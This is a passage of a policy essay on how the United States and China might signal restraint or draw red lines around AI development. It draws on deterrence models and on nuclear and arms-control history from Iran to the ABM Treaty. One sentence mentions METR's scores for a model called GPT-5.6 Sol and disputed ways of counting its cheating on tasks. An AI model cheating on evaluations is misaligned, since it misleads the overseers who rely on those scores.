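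Reiter also finds that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war to gain leverage. If he is right, Beijing is unlikely to use half-controlled sabotage as Schelling's story of the two climbers would suggest. Sunk costs, however, can show Washington that Beijing cares a great deal about American AI, but not which project would make it attack.

### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Tying hands usually depends on *audience costs*, the penalty leaders face for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can make more believable threats because voters can punish them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this penalty in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. Voters cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency. In these crises, no public that opposed the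 use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Leaders also rarely made threats that committed them to act. They usually left the timing, the response or the trigger vague, so that they could later deny that the rival had done what they warned against, or claim that a boycott had fulfilled the threat. This supports Sagan's doubts about vague threats, because voters have nothing definite to hold a president to if he warns only of "consequences" for "reckless" AI development.

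Another possible explanation for the lack of visible punishment is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing do not bluff, so historians never see it imposed. Snyder and Borghard recognise this difficulty, so they looked for signs that the prospect of a penalty had influenced decisions during crises. They found that it had a secondary influence in a few cases where the public was already hawkish.

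Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, report more favourable evidence from a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved a leader seemed to politicians and the public. The two findings are compatible, since people may recognise a clear commitment when they read about one in a survey, even though leaders rarely make one in a crisis.

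For AI, it matters more that authoritarian governments in Snyder and Borghard's cases did not interpret democratic threats as audience-cost theory predicts. Chinese leaders might well doubt that American voters would punish a president for failing to carry out a threat to sabotage a data centre that few of them had heard of.

### Patell and Guest's game of restraint

A state that expects to fall behind wants to know what the leader will do with its lead. Patell and Guest study this situation by adapting Fearon's model of a defender trying to show that it would fight. In their version, the state that is about to become stronger tries to show that it would hold back. Its rival fears "trampling", the use of a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

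The game has three stages.

1. The stronger state is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, while the rival knows only the odds. It chooses a signal and how costly to make it.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. An attack ends the game, and both sides suffer the cost of war.
3. If there has been no attack, the stronger state acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it.

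As an invented example, suppose war gives each side a payoff of −20, and domination gives the rival −100. An aggressive state gets 60 from dominating, and a restrained state gets 0. If neither war nor domination happens, both sides get 0.

A promise of restraint from the stronger state will work if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of domination. Suppose domination is worth 60. With a penalty of 70, even an aggressive state would lose 10 by breaking its promise, so the rival can trust the promise without knowing which type of state it faces. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive state would make the promise, wait until it was strong, and then break it for a net gain of 30.

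Patell and Guest doubt that the threat of damage to its reputation could be enough to make America keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so benefited the United States. Other countries normally punish a state that cheats in their later dealings with it, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them.

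Sunk costs do worse, because an aggressive state would pay more than a restrained one to have its promise of restraint believed. The aggressive state would pay up to 80 to prevent an attack, since the attack would cost it 20 and deprive it of the 60 it hoped to gain. The restrained state would pay only up to 20, so any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. This problem doesn't arise with threats to fight, where the honest state gains more than the liar from being believed. Installment costs also fail to make restraint believable, because both types of state have to pay them however they use their power.

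Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could hand over something valuable and get it back only if it kept its promise. In one version, it would place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as domination, which is valued at 60 in the example. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at once. Patell and Guest say the United States seems very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

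With the payoffs above, the rival cannot learn from any of the four signals which type of state it faces. Tied hands and reducible costs work by changing what an aggressive state would do. They can reveal its type only if an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. It might then refuse to make a sufficiently binding promise, and the refusal would show that it is aggressive.

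These commitments have to survive two changes that could occur between when a state makes a promise and when AI makes it powerful. The first, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*, is that a deposit that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that a restrained government may become aggressive, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

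In the formal version, a rival that would otherwise trust the promise holds back only if the chance of such a change in government is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. With the numbers above, that is 20/100, or 20%. There could be a presidential election before the United States acquired powerful AI, and a Chinese official might easily put the chance of such a change above 20%. This limit applies if the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government. A penalty of 70 would restrain a new government as well as the old one, unless the new one valued domination more highly. Regular diplomacy may help a little, since it gives the rival fresh evidence about who is in charge and what they want.

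The United States could try to remove the option of domination, for example by building only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or that reliably refuse to use them. This would fully reassure Beijing only if it could verify that the known systems were harmless and that there were no secret ones.

### Why doubt about American AI can make restraint easier to show

In the game, the stronger state is certain to get its advantage. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would be much less sure, and that this makes reassurance easier. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample its rivals.

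If the rival puts 60% on each of these, conditional on the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Its expected loss from waiting is 21.6, slightly more than the 20 it would lose in a war, so it attacks. The United States could prevent this by persuading the rival that the chance of trampling, given the advantage, was 55% instead of 60%, which would lower the expected loss to 19.8. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, American diplomats would have to bring that figure down from 60% to 20%. A modest measure might therefore be enough if the rival doubted that the United States would get the advantage, but it would do little if the rival were convinced. The measure might also need to last only a few years if the rival expected to catch up.

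However, measures meant to show restraint can backfire by changing the rival's other estimates. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight rules for secret weapons derived from AI could lead a rival to think such weapons are on the way. If the rules lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of trampling from 60% to 50%, but raised its estimate of the chance that the United States would get the advantage from 60% to 80%, the combined figure would rise from 21.6% to 24%.

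Doubt also helps only if the rival would otherwise expect the worst. If the Chinese government thinks a decisive advantage is an American fantasy, it needs no reassurance, and becoming less sure would make it more dangerous.

### One essay and its readers in Beijing

A costly signal works best if the receiver knows what the sender gave up and why, and with AI the receiver often knows neither. American chip controls cost American firms sales, but Washington might accept that loss because it fears Chinese weapons or because it wants permanent supremacy. A laboratory that publishes figures on how much of its research AI now does may be warning the public, courting investors or advertising its lead. If a company pauses training for safety, a rival may suspect that the work has moved elsewhere. CSET adds that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may weigh the costs differently from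 governments.

An essay that Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026 can be read in very different ways. He called on the AI industry to slow down and wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. A sympathetic reader could see someone who feared AI and did not want an autocracy to benefit from American caution, while a hostile reader could see a plan to slow the race and keep China behind.

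Beijing's public response was hostile. Asked about the essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily described the essay and the support it won from other American AI leaders as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

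Other Americans were arguing against any moratorium on AI at the time. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that both camps wanted to contain China. If they drew the same conclusion from both positions, they could learn nothing about American intentions from either. President Trump, by contrast, called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

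The essay was a weak signal of American restraint even without the hostile readers. Amodei doesn't speak for the US government, and calling for a slowdown is far easier than carrying one out. An aggressive US government would also want the chip restrictions he called for at least as much as a restrained one would.

The Chinese statements are also imperfect evidence of what Beijing believed, because a government may denounce a proposal publicly to get a better one. China Daily still called for cooperation on AI risks that neither country could manage alone.

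Americans have similar trouble deciding whether China's focus on practical applications is genuine. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese state has concentrated its computing power on these applications. This is better evidence than a speech, because a country secretly racing for artificial general intelligence would slow itself down by using scarce chips on factories and robots. But a hidden programme is still possible, since outsiders don't know how many chips China has left for one.

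## What happened when states drew red lines around nuclear programmes?

Nuclear programmes offer the closest precedents for threatening a rival over a capability that is still growing. The United States and Israel have told several governments how far they could go towards a bomb, and some of those governments spent years looking for ways round those limits.

*Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) compares red lines around nuclear programmes and looks for weaknesses that let a state advance its programme while keeping the punishment small. A line is arbitrary if it falls at no natural stopping point, so a small step past it hardly seems worth a war. A line can also be imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Altman had already argued this about territorial crises, where two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area. The paper also distinguishes precision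 from explicitness, since a president can publicly announce a line and still leave people unsure what he has forbidden.

States have exploited each of these weaknesses. In 1968 American officials wanted Israel to promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, replied that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. By that definition, Israel could make the promise and still have the bomb. In 1977 South Africa cancelled a planned nuclear test after Soviet and American satellites found the site, and then built six bombs without testing any. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan not to enrich uranium beyond 5%. Pakistan exceeded that limit anyway, and the United States, which needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, kept sending aid until 1990.

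A ban on building enrichment or reprocessing plants meets these criteria better, because building such a plant is a recognisable, early step. But small centrifuge plants are easy to hide, and many states claim a right to make reactor fuel. A line around intentions would be worse, because intentions are hard to establish. Altman and Miller consulted two lists of states that had pursued nuclear weapons, and the lists differ on Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, decades after the events.

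### Iran and the 2012 line

The line that Prime Minister Netanyahu drew at the United Nations in September 2012 was unusually precise. He held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line just below the "final stage", where Iran would be 90% of the way to enough weapons-grade material. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu*, experts took this to mean the point at which Iran had enough 20% enriched uranium to turn quickly into material for a bomb. BICOM, a British research group that supports Israel, put the amount at 225 kg. (The drawing confused some Israelis, because 90% is also roughly the purity of weapons-grade uranium.)

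Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 20% purity. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. At 20% it is one in five, so the centrifuges have already removed about 135 of the 139 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235.

Netanyahu chose enrichment partly because other countries could see it. In the speech, excerpted by Common Dreams (2012), he called Iran's uranium plants "visible". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measured Iran's uranium stock and reported it every few months, so other countries could track how close Iran was to the line. "Faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down," he predicted, according to the Lebanese site Naharnet.

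Iran stayed below the line but kept enriching. It turned much of its 20% uranium into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. By November 2013 it had made about 410 kg in all, but held only about 196 kg as the gas that centrifuges can enrich further. It also installed thousands of new centrifuges, which Netanyahu's line did not restrict and which would have let it enrich uranium for a bomb faster.

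Iran was already converting uranium into fuel before the speech, so it is less certain that Iran was obeying the letter of the threat while evading its purpose. According to BICOM, the remaining stock was just over 90 kg in August 2012. Iran also had a reactor to supply, and sanctions were hurting it badly. I think the red line had some effect on where the stock levelled off, but I can't tell from the figures how much was due to fear of Israel and how much to the wish for a deal.

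The pause was useful in any case. In November 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20% and to dispose of its stock of 20% uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement then capped enrichment at 3.67% and kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

### From 60% uranium to war

President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. The next year, his administration began to say that any cut in Iran's one-year breakout time was unacceptable. The Arms Control Association's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* calls this the administration's first real red line. Brewer and Nephew predicted its failure in *The new red line on Iran will fail*. By December 2021, nobody had gone to war over the cut, though Brewer and Miller thought the breakout time was probably as short as a month.

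Sabotage did not hold Iran back either. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. By September 2022 it had enough 60% uranium to make a bomb if it enriched it further. That was past the red line Netanyahu had drawn ten years earlier, but Israel did not bomb the plants for almost three more years.

Some Americans concluded that the next red line should be vaguer. Noronha (2024) recommended "a firm but not overly precise red line" in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for JINSA, a Washington group that promotes military ties with Israel. The recommendation depended on the United States first showing a clear record of using force against Iranian provocations. This resembles the hidden-line example, in which vagueness works only if the penalty is heavy and believable.

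By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could make as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Netanyahu said on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon.

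Both could point to the same facts. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox already existed, each with its own purpose. Levite and Dalton (2026) quote him in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. They note that analysts have never agreed on a definition of a threshold state, and propose using the term for a country that could have a nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to build one. Of the two red lines that Hymans and Gratias compared, Iran had long since crossed Netanyahu's, which forbade the capability to make a weapon, but not Obama's, which forbade the weapon itself.

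Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first. The IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. The published red lines on uranium would have been little help to an Iranian official in predicting the war, because Iran's stockpile had exceeded the most precise of them for years.

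The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants and left outsiders with little knowledge of them. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 it still could not say where the 440.9 kg of uranium was. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, and don't know exactly where the plant is.

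A second American and Israeli war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heavy fighting died down in April. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the damaged sites, so the attacks may have delayed the programme for a long time. But Iran now refuses to let inspectors return to those sites. Its nuclear chief argues that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while declining to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). An attack had followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. Trump said on 20 November that he would fight the war again, and JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) relays a report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive.

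### Iraq had to prove that it had nothing

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with any missile that could fly more than 150 km. The line was fairly clear, but Iraq had to prove that it no longer had what was banned. It destroyed many weapons that summer without telling inspectors, and its records weren't good enough to convince anyone later. An AI company that deleted a dangerous model would have similar trouble showing that no copy remained.

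After the inspectors left in 1998, Saddam Hussein maintained doubt about Iraq's weapons. Baliga and Sjöström's model of deterrence by doubt includes only one big power to deter, but Saddam also had to consider Iran, which he had fought for eight years. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react to his refusal of inspections. He could not reassure Washington without also removing Iran's doubt.

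In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors returned, and the 150 km limit on missile range worked well. The inspectors found that one type of missile had exceeded it in tests, and Iraq started destroying those missiles in March 2003. They found no revived nuclear programme, but American officials treated the gaps in Iraq's account as signs of concealment. The invasion began on 20 March, although Iraq was already largely within the limits set for its weapons.

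### North Korea and the line that moved

In his foreword to Levite and Dalton's paper, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, cites Iraq as a case where intelligence failed and North Korea as one where policymakers failed. Washington knew a good deal about North Korea's plutonium but was much less clear about how it would respond.

In 1994 the United States came close to drawing a firm line. North Korea was unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, in view of inspectors, and could have extracted enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an air strike, but it expected a war to cause enormous casualties in South Korea, whose capital lies within range of northern artillery. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil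 and a promise of two power reactors.

The freeze held for eight years, and inspectors could see that it did. But it was incomplete, because it focused on plutonium while North Korea bought centrifuge technology from a Pakistani network. The bargain collapsed after Washington confronted Pyongyang about uranium enrichment in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reprocessed the fuel that had led Clinton to consider bombing.

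The Bush administration was preparing to invade Iraq and drew no line at North Korean reprocessing. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, declined to call the situation a crisis. In May 2003 President George W. Bush said that he would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but he did not say what this meant in practice. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had such weapons and tested one on 9 October 2006. Bush then warned that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. The United States shifted its objection to a later step each time North Korea did what it had opposed.

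Vagueness made this retreat easier but probably didn't cause it. Seoul was as vulnerable to attack in 2003 as in 1994, so a precise line at reprocessing would have been hard to enforce and might only have made the bluff more obvious.

### Syria got no warning

North Korean engineers had spent years helping Syria build a reactor before Bush's warning about transfers, according to American officials, who published photographs in 2008. The reactor, in the desert near the Euphrates, resembled the one at Yongbyon and was well suited to making plutonium.

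Israel had said since 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, that it would not let an enemy build weapons of mass destruction, but it drew no public line around the Syrian site. Syria had disguised the building, and Israel learned what it was from photographs taken inside. In 2007 Israel asked President Bush to destroy it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium. Bush declined to attack on that evidence.

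Israel bombed Syria's reactor on 6 September 2007 and did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. President Bashar al-Assad denied that there had been a reactor, cleared away the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel's silence may have helped prevent retaliation, since Assad had no public humiliation to avenge.

Israel's strike on Syria's reactor worked, but it was not deterrence, because Syria had never received a threat about the reactor. Given the same evidence, Israel was willing to act on a reactor alone, while the United States wanted proof of a weapon.

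### What the targets did with precise lines and vague ones

Iran's response to the 2012 line and South Africa's decision not to test suggest that a precise line can restrain the activity it names while the rest of the programme grows. For this reason, Washington Institute analysts wanted several lines around Iran, to cover a secret dash for a bomb as well as an open one. Additional lines would leave fewer gaps but create more occasions for a war over a minor violation.

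Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. In his view, they favoured tangible indicators over the other side's goals, as Cold War disputes about missile numbers had done. The two North Korean episodes partly support him. The 1994 freeze gave Pyongyang something it wanted, whereas Bush's 2003 statement offered nothing for compliance. But a state's goals can change faster than its stock of centrifuges and are harder to establish. In June 2025, for example, Trump publicly rejected his own intelligence director's view that Iran was not building a weapon.

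Vague lines failed in different ways. North Korea advanced past them because the state threatening it was not willing to carry out any attack it had available. Iran advanced under several American presidents who all said it must never have a nuclear weapon, and then faced two wars when, as far as anyone has shown, it still had none. Because the presidents' wording barely changed, Iran could infer little from it about which of them would attack.

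### The states that stopped before a crisis

Famous cases are a biased sample, because a government that takes a threat seriously may drop its programme before the threat has to be repeated, leaving only a few memos for historians to find. Levite and Dalton estimate that some thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that most stopped short or turned back. Of the seven they name as going further, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons, Israel is assumed to have done so, and Iraq and Iran were halted.

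Among those seven, pressure seems to have failed five times, or 71%. Among all thirty, it failed about 17% of the time. Neither figure measures how well threats work. Many of the other states probably stopped because an ally protected them or because a bomb cost too much. Miller has made a related argument elsewhere, that sanctions look weak because the states most afraid of them give in when threatened, which leaves the determined ones to be sanctioned.

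The opposite bias also occurs, because a threat can get credit for restraining a state that had no plan to advance. Altman and Miller caution that a state that crosses a weak red line has not necessarily done so because the line was weak. Pakistan might have enriched uranium past 5% even if Reagan had chosen a better number.

The same problem would affect AI. If a Chinese warning led an American company to quietly cancel an automated research project, outsiders would see no evidence that the warning had worked, but they would hear about its failure if the company went ahead.

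### How far the comparison with AI goes

Automated AI research resembles a nuclear weapons programme in several ways. Most of the work comes before the red line and has a civilian explanation, and the last step depends on a decision that outsiders can't see. In both cases, inspections can also give an adversary a target by revealing which building houses the crucial research. After Iran's experience, a government might well refuse inspectors for that reason.

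Other features do not.

| | The four nuclear cases | American and Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | The target was far weaker than the United States | Each could do the other enormous harm |
| What inspectors can measure | Kilograms and purity of uranium or plutonium | No agreed unit of capability |
| Legal basis | All four targets had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No treaty limits AI capability |
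| Who runs the programme | The state | Largely private companies |
| What survives an attack | Knowledge, and any material the target has hidden | Knowledge, and any copies of the model |
| Time to respond | Usually years | Possibly months |

The United States or Israel attacked three of the four target states, Iraq, Syria and Iran, but not North Korea, which could have devastated Seoul in response. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the view that fear of retaliation restrains an attacker more than the wording of its red line does. The United States and China can each retaliate against the other's homeland, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres would be harder to believe than the threats against Iran were.

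In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about cooperating. Moscow showed no interest, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Even after the test, China was much weaker than the United States, though large enough to make a war alarming.

The treaty also gave the threats a legitimacy that AI threats would lack. By signing it, the four targets had accepted a rule that allowed the United States, but not them, to have nuclear weapons. China has accepted no such rule for AI, and an American red line would forbid Chinese laboratories to do what American companies are trying to do.

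## What happened when arms-control limits could be read in two ways?

Governments can disagree about what a limit means even after signing it, though they can't dismiss it as a rival's invention, as Beijing could dismiss an American red line on AI. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several limits and then argued for years about what they meant. One dispute was about a measurement, and most of the others were about wording.

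### Measuring an explosion from thousands of kilometres away

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. This limit was better defined than any threshold proposed for AI, because it was a single number for a physical quantity.

Weapon designers can't predict a test's yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reprints their understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

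It was harder for outsiders to tell how large a test had been. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, explains how American analysts did it. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, which seismometers can record from more than 2,000 km away. Analysts measure the height of the first waves to arrive, *A*, and the time that one wave cycle takes, *T*. The magnitude is then

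*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance.

To turn the magnitude into a yield, *Y*, they use

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + a correction for the test site.

Analysts have to derive the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known size. American analysts used American tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987) described this bias in *Physics Today*.

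The constants the US government used were secret, so suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.8. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada then has a magnitude of 5.74. If the correction for Kazakhstan is 0.35, a value the Office of Technology Assessment used, the same test there has a magnitude of 6.09. An analyst who made no correction would estimate the yield at about 410 kilotons. One who corrected by only 0.2 would estimate about 230 kilotons and might report a serious violation, although the test was legal.

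Scientific panels repeatedly told the US government that its correction was too small, and the government raised it several times.

### The accusation and the joint experiment

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some had produced much larger seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had also grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. Some people took this as a sign that Moscow had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it.

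The Office of Technology Assessment was not persuaded that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the limit, depending on the method, but the same method put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests should appear slightly too large. The growth in the Soviet tests also had a possible innocent explanation, since Moscow might have moved its larger explosions from its Arctic site to Kazakhstan.

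Moscow could not easily have used random measurement errors to hide violations, because this kind of cheating becomes easier to detect with more tests. If analysts can estimate a yield to within a factor of two in 95% of cases, a 150-kiloton test would rarely measure above 300 kilotons, but a 200-kiloton test would do so about one time in eight. Over ten tests at 200 kilotons, the chance of at least one reading above 300 would be about 74%, compared with 22% for ten tests at 150 kilotons.

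An error in the correction for the test site shifts every reading in the same direction, so more tests do not expose it. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem, because running the tasks again would not have shown which way of counting cheating was right.

American scientists knew they could calculate the correction for Kazakhstan directly if they learned the true size of one or two Soviet explosions. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and the Senate held back partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Abecassis found a similar circular problem in MAIM's plan for inspections.

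The two governments broke the circle by measuring each other's explosions before they ratified the treaty. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it does so gives the yield. (The hole's position has to be very accurate, because an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.)

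This method was no more accurate than well-calibrated seismology, which could estimate yields to within a factor of 1.3, but it gave seismologists an independent yield estimate to calibrate against. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiments' success led to ratification. In June 1990 the two sides agreed on a new protocol, which allowed measurements near the bomb for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those planned above 35. The treaty entered into force that December.

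The geology doesn't explain why this took 16 years. Negotiators knew in 1974 that they would need calibration tests, and the cable method dated from the mid-1970s. By the late 1980s Moscow had become much more willing to admit foreigners and had already let a private American group set up seismometers near the test site.

### A missile that nobody had defined as heavy

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. According to Aerospace Corporation's history (2021), the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some under construction. Washington worried most about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. The agreement therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles to hold "heavy" ones, but it did not define the boundary between the two.

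American negotiators had asked the Soviet side to define a heavy missile, and it had refused. On the day of the signing, the American delegation stated unilaterally that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light missile. The Soviet delegation did not agree, so the statement did not bind Moscow.

The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing many of its SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50% larger and could carry six separately aimed warheads, where most SS-11s carried one. The two sides had agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%, a second loosely worded limit that helped make room for the SS-19. A silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume.

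Moscow had openly refused the definition, so this was hardly a trick, and the State Department did not call the SS-19 a violation. But American officials had assured Congress in 1972 that the agreement would keep much larger missiles out of those silos, so many Americans felt cheated. In 1977 Melvin Laird, who had been secretary of defence when the agreement was signed, publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating on arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that "legalistic defenses" could be self-defeating if they ignored the political context. This warning seems fair, because a state that relies on a rival's silence and presents it at home as a promise may feel betrayed when the rival does something it never agreed to avoid.

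Negotiators took seven years to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. An American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, attached to a draft treaty of November 1975, still lists the definition as unresolved. The SALT II treaty of 1979, reprinted in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defined one as any missile with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by then, which was the SS-19. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the definition was clear because the negotiators had set the limit just above the missile that had caused the dispute.

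### Lasers, a radar and a speed limit

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in May 1972, restricted defences against long-range missiles. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration negotiated it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. An agreement that serves several purposes can attract more supporters, but they may disagree later about what it was for.

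The treaty banned developing or testing missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. It described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Lasers were a distant prospect, so the two sides added a statement that they would discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles".

For 13 years American administrations told Congress that the ban on space-based systems also covered lasers. On this narrow reading, the word "currently" showed that the list of parts was only an example. In October 1985 President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced a broader reading. It rested on the argument that a separate statement about lasers would have been unnecessary if the ban already covered them. On this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space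 and would have to negotiate only before deploying them. This suited Reagan, who wanted to build such defences.

The treaty's wording had hardly mattered until the United States wanted to do something it might forbid. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, rejected the new reading, and so did Moscow. Within about a week, Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was justified but the American programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went further, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading.

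The United States and the Soviet Union disputed the purpose of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a missile defence inland, but it exempted radars that tracked satellites. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet border, facing across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Its location and direction suggested otherwise, and in 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it broke the treaty. The ambiguity was mostly a cover story, made possible by the exemption for satellite tracking.

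The treaty also did not define the "strategic" missiles that defences must not be able to stop. In the 1990s the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, and Russia feared that these would work against its long-range ones too. In 1997, after about four years of talks, the two countries and three other former Soviet republics agreed on a test. Neither side would try out these defences against a target that flew faster than 5 km/s or had a range of more than 3,500 km. (A missile needs a speed of about 5 km/s to fly that far, so the two numbers describe nearly the same target. One that flies 10,000 km reaches about 7 km/s.)

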